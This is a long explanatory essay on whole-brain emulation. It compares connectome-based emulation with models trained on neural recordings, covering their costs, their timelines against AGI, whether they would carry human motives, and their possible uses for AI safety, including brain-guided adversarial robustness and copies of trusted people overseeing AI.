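Unlike activity-trained models, the fly models include a measured map of a real brain. But they don't reproduce the fly's full behaviour or its capacity to learn, so they don't reach level 4. A level 5 claim would also need evidence that the model behaves like the particular fly that was mapped, not just like a fly. Calling a structural model "uploaded" was therefore as generous as calling most activity-trained models "emulations".

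*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* reports that Eon also wants to build a full digital emulation of a mouse brain within two years, and calls that schedule ambitious. According to Schons, a large programme funded by the US National Institutes of Health aims to have scanned only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Unless someone else maps a whole mouse brain much sooner, most of the wiring in a 2028 emulation would have to be inferred.

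### What recordings avoid and what they replace

A structural emulation of a person needs a scan, a way to turn the scan into a working model, and enough computers to run it. An activity-trained model avoids some of this work but often replaces it with another difficulty.

A human brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses. If it takes about 100 bits to describe what each one connects, its strength and its type, the total is 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 2 petabytes. Scanning a brain in this detail destroys the tissue, so a team that later discovers it failed to label an important molecule can't go back to the same brain.

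Recording a living person avoids that risk, because researchers can repeat or extend the session. But a recording yields information much more slowly. Suppose an implant covers 1,000 neurons and each provides 5 bits a second, a generous figure for cells that often fire only a few times a second. The time needed to collect as many bits as the synapses hold would be

1.7 × 10¹⁶ ÷ (1,000 × 5) = 3.4 × 10¹² seconds,

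or more than 100,000 years. If the implant covered all 86 billion neurons, the same sum would come to about 11 hours. This is only an illustration. A copy may not need every bit about every synapse, because different wirings can do the same job, and a bit about spikes isn't automatically a bit about wiring. But it shows that the main problem is how few neurons researchers can record.

Turning a brain scan into a working model requires the rules by which neurons respond and change. Koene calls finding these rules the translation challenge, and some writers call it functionalization. Researchers understand neurons' responses over milliseconds to seconds much better than learning over hours or days. Most large brain simulations leave out lasting changes in neurons.

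An activity-trained model has the advantage of learning fast responses from recordings, so it doesn't need explicit rules for them. This training is a form of system identification, which means working out how an unknown system behaves from its inputs and outputs. In the MIRI interview, Koene said that the 2008 report concentrated on structural data and didn't explicitly address system identification, which he regarded as fundamental to deciding how much detail an emulation needs.

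Training on neural activity doesn't solve the problem of slow change in the brain. A model with the wrong learning rules might resemble someone taking benzodiazepines, who can still talk and reason but may struggle to form new memories. Both routes face this problem, but the structural route may have an advantage in the long run. If the rules are mostly the same in everyone, researchers could work them out once, from neurons in a dish or in animals, and apply them to each new scan. Activity-trained models can similarly reuse a shared core, but current cores learn how neurons respond, not how they change.

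Schons estimates that simulating the human brain with the simplest neuron models would need about 20,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the simulation would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. It would probably run slower than a real brain, because the chips would spend most of their time moving data. Simulating a mouse brain would need only about 20 GPUs.

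Activity-trained models avoid most of this cost. The largest *OmniMouse* network takes up a small fraction of one GPU's memory, because it models part of the visual cortex and stores no synapses. A model of a human brain with one byte per synapse would fill 170 terabytes, or more than 2,000 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. That would still cost about a tenth of Schons's estimate, but far more than a chatbot. Nobody knows how many parameters a model would need to keep a person's memories and skills, so the saving is only certain for models that leave out much of the person.

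Engineers might distill a structural emulation into a smaller network that takes less computation to run. An activity-trained model learns directly from a biological brain, so it doesn't need an emulation to exist first, but a brain is a much worse source of training data than an emulation.

How much this matters depends on the time span. A few seconds of someone's responses may be fairly easy to imitate. How a person's beliefs change over a year is much harder, because the training data would have to cover long stretches of that person's life. A finished emulation running faster than real time could produce years of data in less than a year, but recording a year of a living person's life takes a year. Recording more people at once mostly helps a model learn what they have in common, not what is particular to one of them.

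Advanced AI could therefore speed up different parts of the two routes. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the structural route dramatically, because it depends on a long series of physical steps. Better software could trace neurons almost for free, but the tissue would still need weeks of chemical treatment, and cultured neurons would still need months to mature before experiments. In the recording-driven route, better software could design networks and choose experiments, but surgery, safety trials and long recordings would take as long as they do now.

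### Timing and advanced AI

One reason Sandberg and Bostrom gave for forecasting emulation was the risk that other technologies, such as AI, would overtake it. As of 2026, many people who work on AI safety think AGI is likely to arrive between 2031 and 2036.

Most of the dates for human emulation fall after that window. Schons's late 2040s is more than a decade too late, and so is Shiu's approach if it needs a connectome on the same schedule. The workshop's structural date of 2034 falls inside the window only if the five years of construction overlap with the ten years of development. The recording-driven date of 2031 falls at the very start, but it is the least credible date for a complete human emulation because researchers can record so little of a human brain.

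If AGI arrives in 20 years, around 2046, the recording-driven working group's date of 2044 would come just before it, and an optimistic version of Schons's forecast would come soon after. The choice between the routes would then depend much more on the quality of the copy than on a few years' difference.

A project started now could be useful for research before AGI even if it didn't produce a human emulation by then. It might produce a macaque model, or a general model of how people respond to speech and pictures. But calling either one a human emulation achieved before AGI would mean changing the definition of emulation to meet the deadline.

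If AGI removed most of the software bottlenecks, the structural route might need only a year or a few years of scanning, cell experiments and animal tests to produce a human emulation. The recording-driven route's lead might then be short, and the structural copy would probably be more faithful. This is speculation about AI systems that don't exist yet, and a missed biological detail could add years to the work.

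### Whether it is the same thing sooner

The boldest version of the proposal is that recordings will produce a level 5 copy of a brain earlier than scanning will. The evidence for this is weak. In mice and people, the obstacle is physical access to the neurons, which larger networks and more computing power cannot provide. In worms, where access is much easier, predictions drift over long rollouts and models have struggled to beat simple forecasts. A supporter could say that these are early models trained on little data, and that language models also looked unimpressive at a small scale. That is a reason to keep testing the claim, but not to predict when such a copy will exist.

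A small animal would be the right place to test this. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested training an invertebrate before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation kept the trained response. To run a similar test with recordings, researchers could teach a group of zebrafish to avoid a coloured light, record each fish without ever showing it the light, and then show the light to each fish's model. A successful structural scan should contain the changed synapses, but an activity-trained model would have to learn the response from traces of it in recordings of other behaviour. Success would be strong evidence that recordings can capture memories an animal isn't using at the time. If the models failed, longer recordings might help, but only if they happened to include the memory in use.

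It is much easier to defend the claim that recordings will sooner produce a model that falls short of a copy. Sensory twins already adapt quickly to new mice, and no structural model of the mouse cortex has a comparable range. Similar models of behaviour, speech or movement could help with brain implants, drug research and basic neuroscience. Rao describes the aim of the lo-fi work as a "good-enough model of the brain", which is accurate as long as the purpose is specified, because a model good enough to plan an experiment may not be good enough to stand in for a person.

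If such a model is called an emulation, funders comparing routes may think they are choosing between a cheap copy of the brain and an expensive one, when the cheap option only predicts the brain's activity. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the objectives of brain emulation, so a few misdirected grants or careers could make a noticeable difference. Models built from brain structure can cause the same confusion, as Eon's fly did.

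The strongest argument for recordings is that they are a step towards the structural route, which needs them to complete and check its models. In their comparison table, the workshop's participants listed as a benefit that lo-fi models could help adjust structural emulations, and noted that the structural route could use all the data the lo-fi route collects. The structural working group also thought combining the two could be worthwhile.

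The recordings will matter even more in large brains, where researchers can map far more than they can record. Schons expects researchers to rely increasingly on inferring a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules. To learn how to do this, they need animals in which they have measured activity as well as structure and molecules. An activity-trained model could help by filling gaps in short recordings, as the digital twin of the MICrONS mouse did, and by suggesting which neurons to stimulate next. But researchers would need to check its predictions against real neurons before using them to fit a structural model, or its errors would pass into that model.

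Schons thinks that about $100 million could pay for an organised effort to record and scan the whole brains of several adult insects or young fish. The first zebrafish dataset with both recordings and scans has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and he expects later ones to be much cheaper. With several such animals, researchers could train one model on activity alone and build a second from the wiring and a third from both. They could then test all three on the same unfamiliar stimuli and perturbations to see how much the wiring map adds.

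## Whether such a model would have human motivations

AI safety researchers are interested in brain emulation mainly because of the inheritance argument, which Bostrom set out in 2014. Nobody knows how to write down human values precisely enough to build them into a machine, but a copy of a person would already have that person's motives. According to Mineault and colleagues, Bostrom also thought that people could predict an emulation's behaviour from their experience of other people, and that the huge investment required would give the world time to prepare.

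Bostrom's argument assumes a detailed biophysical simulation. If engineers copy all the relevant parts of a brain, they also copy whatever makes its owner kind or ambitious, even if they can't identify it. A model trained on neural activity has none of those parts, so it can learn a motive only if the motive affected the recorded activity and capturing that effect improves the model's predictions.

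Participants at Foresight's Berkeley workshop compared the two routes in a table that Rao published. They said structural emulation would solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that suit people, because a sufficiently faithful copy of a human would be aligned with humans. For the recording-driven route, they listed "human-like aligned AGI" as something to create. The structural working group also considered its own route safer.

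### From hunger to ambition

People don't have to learn that pain is bad or that food is good when they are hungry. These built-in motivations are called innate drives, and they also include thirst, fear, sleep, sex, parental care and affection. They depend heavily on the hypothalamus, an almond-sized region at the base of the brain that monitors the state of the body, and on the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord.

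Adults also want things that no gene could specify, such as money or a good reputation. The best-understood link between drives and learned goals is dopamine, a neuromodulator that neurons in the upper brainstem send to much of the rest of the brain. Many of these neurons fire more when things go better than expected and less when they go worse. In the standard theory, they signal a reward prediction error:

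*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next state) − *V*(current state)

Here *r* is the reward the animal has just received, and *V* is the total reward it expects from a given state onwards. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The animal then adjusts its expectation by a fraction *α* of the error:

*V*(current state) ← *V*(current state) + *αδ*

If a tone always comes before a drink, the tone gradually acquires some of the drink's value. Money could become attractive in a similar way, because people exchange it for food and other things they already want. Mineault and colleagues consider the details of this process an open question.

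Researchers understand unusually well how songbirds learn one goal, which is to copy a tutor's song. A young bird memorises the song of an older tutor and then practises. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when its own song sounds better than expected and pause when it sounds worse. This signal comes from higher brain areas that have learned the tutor's song. Some human tastes and cultural values might develop in a similar way, but this is an extrapolation from birds.

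Real rewards are also more complicated than a fixed number *r*. Water is very rewarding to a thirsty animal but stops being so once it has drunk enough. Food never loses its appeal as completely, perhaps because the body can store fat. What people find rewarding also changes with age and social setting. A model that copied how someone pursues a reward, but not how they stop wanting it once they have enough, could be more dangerous than the person.

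### Byrnes's learning and steering systems

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes bases his theory of human motivation on the difference between what brains learn and what they start with. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* assigns more than 90 per cent of the brain, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, to a "Learning Subsystem" that starts out rather like an untrained neural network and acquires its content from experience. The rest, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the "Steering Subsystem". Its circuits come mostly from the genes and send the learning regions rewards and other training signals. Byrnes argues that all human desires, including higher ones such as compassion, ultimately derive from these circuits.

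Recent maps of the brain's cell types fit the idea that evolution had to build each drive separately. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint, reports that deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types, even though the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. It proposes that learning regions grow by repeating a standard module, while steering regions grow by adding specialised cell types. But the evidence is indirect, because the same deep regions also control breathing, heartbeat and body temperature, which need specialised circuits too.

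The division between learning and steering regions may be less clean than Byrnes suggests. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk article that broadly shares his view, describes the steering regions as relatively static but not completely fixed. Mineault and colleagues say that Byrnes also allows for some adjustment during life. The learning regions may not start out blank either. The human genome holds about a gigabyte of information, far too little to list every connection in the brain, but Mineault and colleagues argue in their chapter on evolution that its wiring rules give the brain rich starting assumptions.

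Songbirds are harder for the theory to explain, because their learning regions help produce the reward signal as well as receive it. Byrnes could reply that something innate makes a young bird care about its tutor's song. Mineault and colleagues call his work a valuable synthesis but don't evaluate it separately from other proposals, so the theory is best treated as a plausible hypothesis.

If Byrnes is roughly right, a perfect model of an adult's cortex would contain many of the person's learned habits and values, since the learning regions store these. The model might behave in character for some time, but it would lack the circuits that make the person hungry, frightened or lonely and that keep reshaping what the person wants. If more of the cortex is innate than Byrnes thinks, cortical recordings would capture more of a person's motivation, but the model would still need a substitute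 for the hypothalamus.

### What recordings of the cortex miss

Most of the mammalian recordings used to train today's brain models come from the cortex. Few reach the hypothalamus, which in a mouse lies roughly five millimetres below the surface of the brain. In any species, a recording of electrical activity would also miss the hormones and peptides that the hypothalamus relies on heavily.

Pooling data across animals works well for visual neurons but may work less well for the steering regions. If those regions consist of many specialised cell types, learning about one type will reveal less about the others.

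A network might still infer a drive from its effects elsewhere in the brain. Hunger changes what an animal notices and how fast it moves, and some of this shows up in the cortex. To learn the connection, though, the network needs recordings in which the strength of the drive varies. Laboratories often limit how much a mouse drinks so that it will perform tasks for water. If every recording comes from a thirsty mouse, thirst hardly varies in the data, so the network can't learn its effects.

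### What a person does and what a person wants

Even a model that predicted everything a person did would not reveal what the person wanted. Researchers call the attempt to infer goals from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person using two unknowns. One is a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation. The other is a planner *p*, which turns those scores into choices and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *π*:

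*p*(*R*) = *π*

This is like knowing that two numbers add up to 10 and trying to work out what they are.

Suppose that Anna never smokes at work and always smokes at parties. Each row of this table explains everything she does.

| What Anna wants | How she turns it into action |
|---|---|
| To smoke at parties but not at work | Plans perfectly |
| Never to smoke | Plans well, but gives in when others are smoking |
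| To smoke everywhere | Plans well, but worries too much about her colleagues' opinion |
| To smoke at work but not at parties | Always does what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | Follows fixed habits |

The "plans perfectly" explanation is available for any behaviour at all. One simply gives a score of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The opposite explanation, in which the person always does what she wants least, is available too. If −*p* is a planner that treats every score as its negative, then

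−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*

because the two minus signs cancel.

Watching Anna in more places doesn't solve the problem, since anyone can extend each explanation to cover whatever she does there. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows her behaviour perfectly, and someone with a perfect predictive model of it would be in the same position.

Scientists usually choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that this doesn't identify the correct one. A program for "Anna follows fixed habits" needs little more than a list of her behaviour. A program with all her goals reversed is about as long as one with the correct goals, because the reversal adds only two minus signs.

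The correct explanation is probably longer than the habit one, because it has to spell out her biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planning would have to include differences like that. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the correct explanation is longer but don't prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation. Their results also assume that the programming language wasn't designed to make the right answer short.

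Anna's friends would have little trouble choosing between the rows. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others usually want and what mistakes they usually make. They show that observation alone can't supply these assumptions.

An exact copy of Anna would at first refuse a cigarette at work and accept one at a party, whichever row was correct. Suppose engineers then improved the copy's planning so that it made fewer mistakes. If Anna really wants to smoke only at parties, the improved copy would carry on as before. If she wants never to smoke, it would quit, and if she wants to smoke everywhere, it would start smoking at work. Anyone who wanted to make the copy smarter, or to give Anna's goals to a different AI system, would need to know which row was correct. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem that shows how badly a wrong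 guess could turn out. Without further assumptions, for any policy a system follows, there is some possible goal for which it does at least half as badly as the worst possible combination of policy and goal.

The rows also lead to different guesses about situations nobody has recorded. At an office party where others are smoking, the Anna who gives in to company would probably smoke, while the Anna who fears her colleagues' opinion probably wouldn't. A model trained on Anna's neural activity would have to make the same kind of guess.

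### What dopamine recordings add

Brain recordings should narrow the choice, because goals and planning depend partly on different circuits. If dopamine neurons signal prediction errors, a researcher can rearrange the earlier equation to recover the reward:

*r* = *δ* + *V*(current state) − *γV*(next state)

The researcher also needs to know *V*, but can reconstruct it by adding up past errors if the recording starts early enough. Suppose a mouse initially expects nothing and then receives sips of water, each worth 1. The error on the first sip is 1. If *α* is 0.1, the mouse then expects 0.1, so the error on the second sip is 0.9. After 30 sips, the next error is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, although the mouse likes the water as much as ever. Someone who recorded only the trained mouse might wrongly conclude that it didn't care about water.

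Recordings of Anna's dopamine neurons could rule out some rows of the table. If the neurons fired in a burst whenever someone unexpectedly offered her a cigarette, she would probably not be indifferent to smoking. This inference relies on the reasonable assumption that a burst means "better than expected", which comes from many earlier experiments and not from Anna's own data.

Dopamine is much less useful for deciding whether Anna is happy to smoke at parties or wishes she could stop, because nicotine is rewarding either way. The dopamine signal shows what trains her habits, whereas her wish to quit is a goal she might defend after thinking about it. Which of them counts as what she really wants is partly an ethical question.

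There are practical difficulties too. Mineault and colleagues note that dopamine neurons carry a mixture of signals, which depend on the animal's internal state and change over time. Brain scans have found prediction-error signals in the human striatum, a deep region that receives a lot of dopamine, but most human studies use simple gambling tasks that isolate one mechanism. Inverse reinforcement learning has so far worked only on small problems, and few researchers have tried combining it with brain data. Mineault and colleagues think the combination could help, particularly if researchers study more natural decisions.

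The drives behind affection, parental care and other social behaviour are among the least understood. The argument that an emulation would be safe because it inherits human motivations depends mostly on these drives, rather than on ones like thirst.

### Inferring the brain's objectives from its activity

Some researchers hope to use recordings of the cortex to infer the brain's loss functions, the quantities that its learning reduces. They train artificial networks on different objectives, such as recognising objects or predicting the next word, and compare the networks' internal activity with the brain's. If one objective consistently gave the best match, it might be the brain's own.

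Mineault and colleagues reviewed this work and concluded that current methods can't identify the brain's objectives. In one study, researchers recorded the brain activity of English speakers listening to podcasts. A network trained to predict the next word matched it no better than one trained to translate German into English. The listeners presumably weren't translating German, so a good match doesn't show that a network and a brain have the same objective.

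Scores on Brain-Score, a public benchmark for comparing artificial networks with brains, have also been roughly flat for six years across nine visual datasets. Mineault and colleagues suggest that the competing networks are too similar, that the tests don't distinguish well between objectives, and that small changes in scoring can reorder the results. They recommend more demanding tests, a wider variety of networks, and experiments on living animals.

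Better tests may identify the objectives of the visual cortex without revealing much about motivation. Mineault and colleagues say that regions outside the sensory and motor systems remain hard to understand with these methods. One would expect to find most of a person's plans and preferences in those regions.

### The case for optimism

A network that predicts an animal's behaviour in many situations may have to learn something about the animal's motives. For example, a model trained to predict when a mouse will leave its nest over many weeks could memorise thousands of separate trips, but this wouldn't help it predict new ones. A single variable that rises with time since the last meal and falls when the mouse eats would predict most trips. The more varied the recordings, the harder it is for a network to predict them well without variables like this.

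Mineault and colleagues make the related argument that only a small proportion of possible intelligent systems would behave in ways that are safe for people. They argue that training on neural activity, giving the model a body, and using a connectome each rule out some of these systems, and that the remaining ones may be more human. They say this premise needs careful examination, and that the safety of such models depends on assumptions that are hard to evaluate.

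Language models also give some grounds for optimism. They have no hypothalamus and aren't trained on brain recordings, yet they can often identify what most people would find cruel, unfair or embarrassing. Centaur predicts many of the choices that people make in psychology experiments. People's writing and choices must therefore contain a lot of information about what they care about. Neural recordings should contain more, including information about feelings that people hide or don't notice.

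A model can represent a motive without having it. A language model, for example, can describe hunger in detail without ever looking for food. A model that controls a simulated body has something that works like hunger, whether or not it feels anything, if it has a variable that rises when the body runs short of energy and makes the model search for food. But if the model was trained on recordings from a mouse that was fed at eight every evening, it may have learned to search for food at that time instead. Either mechanism would fit the recordings equally well, and the two would produce different behavior only when someone changed the feeding time.

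The optimistic argument is stronger for common motives that vary a lot in the data than for rare ones. A year of someone's recordings might include hundreds of small acts of generosity but no occasion when the person had to risk their life for a stranger.

### Whose motives the model would have

Most activity-trained models learn from many animals or people, which makes it unclear whose motives they would inherit. Mineault and colleagues cite a proposal by Sarma and Hay that human values have three sources: drives shared with other mammals, human cognition, and culture. Pooling data does little harm to shared drives such as hunger, which almost everyone has, but it is more of a problem for values that differ between cultures and individuals.

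Pooled preferences may not even be consistent. Imagine three people who rank money, family and freedom differently:

- The first prefers money to family and family to freedom.
- The second prefers family to freedom and freedom to money.
- The third prefers freedom to money and money to family.

Two of the three people prefer money to family, two prefer family to freedom, and two prefer freedom to money. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would have circular preferences, even though each person's preferences are consistent. This is Condorcet's paradox. Long recordings of each person would reduce the problem, because a model that had seen enough of one person's earlier choices could infer whom it was imitating.

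### How motives could change

At the Berkeley workshop, Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford argued that successful emulations should start with the same values as biological humans, so nobody would have to specify them. She was concerned about "value drift", the possibility that those values change afterwards.

If a model can't learn, its long-term motives are frozen. It might never get over a loss or tire of a hobby. If it learns by the wrong rule, its motives could gradually become quite different from the person's. Suppose that the strength of a preference, *w*, moves a small fraction *η* of the way each day towards whatever the model's reward signals reinforce, *r*. After *t* days,

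*w*(*t*) = *r* + (*w*(0) − *r*)(1 − *η*)^*t*

If *η* is 1 per cent, half of the original difference between *w* and *r* is gone after 69 days, and less than 3 per cent is left after a year. By then, the model's preference depends almost entirely on the reward signal and very little on the copied preference *w*(0). Real adult values are probably more stable than this, and the figures are only an illustration. But they show why an accurate copy of the cortex might not be enough if the rewards that train it are wrong. Small chemical changes can affect people's motives too. Antidepressants, for example, alter some people's emotional responses.

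The values common in a population of emulations can also change without any emulation changing its own values. Avramidou applied the idea of natural selection to emulations, which could be copied much more easily than people. Suppose one of 100 emulations likes making copies of itself, and its kind doubles in number every month. After seven months there are 128 of that kind and 99 others. Avramidou suggested shaping the environment so that selection favours cooperation with humans, who could then benefit too.

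### Aggression and the pursuit of power

A faithful copy would inherit bad motives along with good ones. Mineault and colleagues cite aggression and power-seeking as problems for the inheritance argument, and note that people wage war, favour their own groups and often fail to cooperate. Copying an exemplary person wouldn't remove the problem. Even identical twins can lead very different lives, so a copy in new circumstances might not keep behaving as the original had. But Mineault and colleagues also point out that an emulation would only have to be safer than the alternatives to be an improvement.

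One proposal is to copy only selected human traits, such as the capacity to cooperate. Byrnes proposes, more specifically, to work out how the innate drives behind social and moral feelings operate, edit them, and build them into an AI system. Both proposals require knowing which part of a system produces which motive. That might be possible in a structural emulation with a labelled hypothalamus. In an activity-trained model, aggression may be spread across millions of parameters that also serve other purposes, so removing it could change much else.

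A model trained on laboratory recordings could also seem more peaceful than the person or animal it copies, because a mouse that lives alone has no rival to fight and a volunteer in a scanner has no opportunity to seize power. Good behaviour under ordinary conditions is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks aggression.

### Experiments that would test a model's motives

Larval zebrafish would be a good first test, since a microscope can record activity in the hypothalamus along with most of the brain. Researchers could record fish at several levels of hunger as they hunt simulated prey, train a model on some levels, and test its predictions on the others. This would show whether the model had learned how hunger works or only how a fish behaves at each recorded level.

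To test whether a model of a mouse gets hungry, researchers could record a mouse for several weeks with food always available, train a model on the recordings, and connect it to a simulated body that uses up energy. They would then remove the food from the simulated cage. If the model had learned hunger, it should search more widely, take more risks, eat more when the food came back, and then stop. If it had learned only the mouse's feeding schedule, it would visit the empty feeder at the usual hour and return to its nest. The researchers could compare its behaviour with that of the real mouse during a short fast.

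Psychologists have a standard test of whether an animal acts for a reward or from habit. A mouse learns to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar water. The experimenter then lets it eat as many pellets as it wants, and watches which lever it presses when neither delivers anything. A mouse that was pressing to get pellets will now favour the sugar-water lever, while a mouse acting from habit will press as before. A model of the mouse should switch levers in the same circumstances as the real mouse.

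**Whether it would work harder or take risks for the same reward.** Two mice might both press a lever five times for a pellet, though one would press up to 100 times and the other would give up at 20. Recordings made at five presses could look the same for both. Researchers could therefore train a model of each mouse on tasks that require one to ten presses per pellet, then test it at 20, 50 and 100. A harder test would add a different kind of deterrent, such as a brightly lit open space that the mouse has to cross to reach the food. To predict when the mouse gives up, the model would have to weigh hunger against fear as that mouse does.

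Mineault and colleagues propose testing AI agents with similar conflicts, in which an agent has to balance rewards against risks or divide limited resources between tasks. They would check whether the agent resembles animals and people in its attitude to risk, its preference for earlier rewards, and how its choices shift with context.

These experiments would be more informative if researchers built three models of each mouse, the first trained on behaviour alone, the second on behaviour and activity in the cortex, and the third on behaviour and activity in the cortex, hypothalamus and dopamine neurons. If all three predicted the mouse's response to new deterrents equally well, neural data would add little to what behaviour shows about motives. If the third did much better, models would need recordings from the deep regions that current methods rarely reach. Each model would also have to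 predict better than a model of an average mouse to show anything about individual motives.

A longer experiment could test whether a model's preferences drift away from those of the mouse it copies. Researchers would give the mouse and the model similar experiences for two months and repeat the cost tests every week. The mouse's preferences would change too, so they would check whether the model's changed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

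Researchers could search for situations in which a model behaves differently from the animal. According to Rao, Mitelut's work under his Foresight grant includes modelling reward and value in rodents and analysing adversarial attacks on models of behaviour, meaning inputs chosen to make a model fail. If such attacks reliably disrupted a mouse model's preferences, models of people might be vulnerable too.

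Human volunteers could take part in milder versions. They might choose between sums of money, waiting times, boring tasks and gifts to strangers, while researchers trained a model on some choices and tested it on others. This could show whether the model had learned how patient or generous a volunteer is when the stakes are small. It wouldn't show how the volunteer, or the volunteer's copy, would behave with real power over other people.

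## What such models could do for AI safety, and against it

Some uses of brain recordings in AI safety don't require copying anyone's motives. For example, recordings can help engineers train an image classifier without a model of a whole brain. Other uses, such as having copies of trusted people supervise powerful AI, would work only if the copies were faithful. Researchers have run experiments on classifiers, but the case for trusted copies rests on argument.

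### Training image classifiers with neural data

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. Classifiers have a weakness that people mostly lack, because an attacker can alter a picture too slightly for anyone to notice and still make the program give the wrong answer. Given a picture *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker looks for the change *δ* that gives

the largest error( *f*(*x* + *δ*), *y* ), with no pixel changing by more than *ε*

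where *f* is the classifier. In the usual attack, called projected gradient descent (PGD), a program calculates which way to change each pixel to increase the error, moves every pixel slightly in that direction, trims any change larger than *ε*, and repeats.

If brains resist such attacks, a network that learns to respond like a brain might too. Mineault and colleagues knew of nobody who had tested this directly by training a network on neural data at scale, but they found four experiments in which researchers trained classifiers on labelled pictures and used neural recordings as an additional guide.

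| Recordings | How researchers used them | Test | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 neurons, mouse V1 | Matched the network's activity to the neurons' | Random noise | 13–23 points |
| 188 neurons, macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT) | Matched the network's activity to the neurons' | Weak PGD attacks | 10–21 points |
| 102 neurons, macaque V1 | Put a model of V1 at the front of the network | Strong PGD attacks | 18–37 points |
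| 458 neurons, macaque V1 | Trained the network to predict the neurons' responses as a second task | Distorted images | 9 points |

These are large gains from few neurons, but most of the comparisons were with undefended networks. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers for the altered pictures. A method that beats an undefended network may still be worse than adversarial training.

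Mineault and colleagues compared the two in a simulation, using an adversarially trained artificial network in place of the brain. They trained "student" networks on simple artificial signals modelled on handwritten digits. Some students learned only the correct labels, while others also learned to match the first network's internal activity on unaltered examples. With the smallest training set, students trained only on labels were 45 per cent accurate under attack, and those that also matched the activity were 62 per cent accurate. Ordinary adversarial training, with no brain stand-in, gave 68 per cent. Combining adversarial training with activity matching added at most one point, which engineers could also gain by roughly doubling the computing power.

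In a second simulation, with small photographs, the benefit shrank as the researchers added noise to the robust network's activity, and eventually vanished. This is a serious limitation because real recordings are noisy. A sensory twin could help, because its predictions leave out much of the noise in the recordings. Mineault and colleagues still describe the direct path from neural data to robust AI as "rather narrow", and are more hopeful that studying how brains achieve robustness will inspire new algorithms.

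Later work has strengthened the evidence that the content of the recordings matters. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), Shao, Ren and colleagues studied classifiers guided by activity from seven areas of the human visual cortex. The classifiers resisted PGD attacks better when the guidance came from areas further along the visual pathway. Guidance from random noise, or from brain responses to the wrong pictures, did not produce these gains.

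Shao and colleagues also tested a popular explanation, that brain data teach a network to rely on coarse shapes instead of fine texture. The guided networks relied more on coarse detail, and more still on a band of medium detail that people use to recognise objects. Across the networks, reliance on the medium band correlated almost perfectly with robustness (a rank correlation of 0.98). But when they trained new networks to favour that band directly, robustness did not improve and sometimes fell. Training networks to favour coarse detail improved robustness only modestly. Nobody yet knows what the networks learn from the brain that makes them more robust. The comparison networks again had no adversarial training.

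Robustness and similarity to the brain don't always go together. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from macaque V4 and IT. The networks resembled one another closely but differed from the recordings. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how networks sort images. But *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports a brain-like feature in robust networks that standard ones lack. Robust networks may therefore react to small changes in a picture much as a brain does, while organising pictures differently overall. Either way, a classifier doesn't need to work like a brain to be robust.

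### Copies of trusted people

The larger hopes depend on the inheritance argument, that a copy of a person would keep the person's values. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, written with help from an AI model, considers three such hopes and finds each weak.

**Trusted judgement at scale.** If a few people were wise and honest enough to oversee powerful AI, thousands of copies of them could provide far more oversight. The author objects that the copies would probably arrive after advanced AI and cost much more per hour than either AI or the people themselves. A slightly inaccurate copy might also be "effectively drunk or insane". Developers can inspect and test a language model much more thoroughly than a person, and even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy in circumstances no human has lived in.

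Researchers could study an emulation to learn how human values work, then apply the lessons to AI built from scratch. This would take fewer copies, so cost matters less. But language models have already learned a great deal about values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people or run experiments with volunteers. Neuroscientists would also learn about the brain's reward circuits long before anyone finished an emulation. The most valuable thing to learn from an emulation may be how a person's values develop over years of reflection, but the author thinks this is the hardest thing to emulate and check.

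**A human starting point for stronger AI.** Engineers could begin with a faithful copy of a human brain and gradually make it more intelligent, in the hope that it stayed fundamentally human. Everyone else would have to stop improving de novo AI in the meantime, which the author considers unlikely without a global moratorium. Small chemical changes alter people's personalities, and a large increase in intelligence would be a much bigger intervention. Its effects might be harder to interpret than those of changes to a system that engineers had designed.

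The author therefore thinks that spending on emulation now would matter mainly if governments agreed to a moratorium and it then collapsed too soon. Suppose a moratorium has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, an emulation takes *T* months to build, and earlier spending saves *Δ* months. The spending makes a difference only if the collapse falls between the earlier and later finishing dates, which has a probability of about

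*hΔ* e^(−*hT*)

This probability is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals *Δ*/(e*T*). With *T* at 12 months and *Δ* at 0.3 months, the author's estimate for $100 million, it is at most 0.9 per cent. The author lowers it to 0.3 per cent because the timing is unlikely to be ideal, then multiplies it by a 1 per cent chance that emulations are useful and a moratorium happens, and by an assumed cut of 10 percentage points in existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. The $100 million would reduce existential risk by about 0.0003 percentage points.

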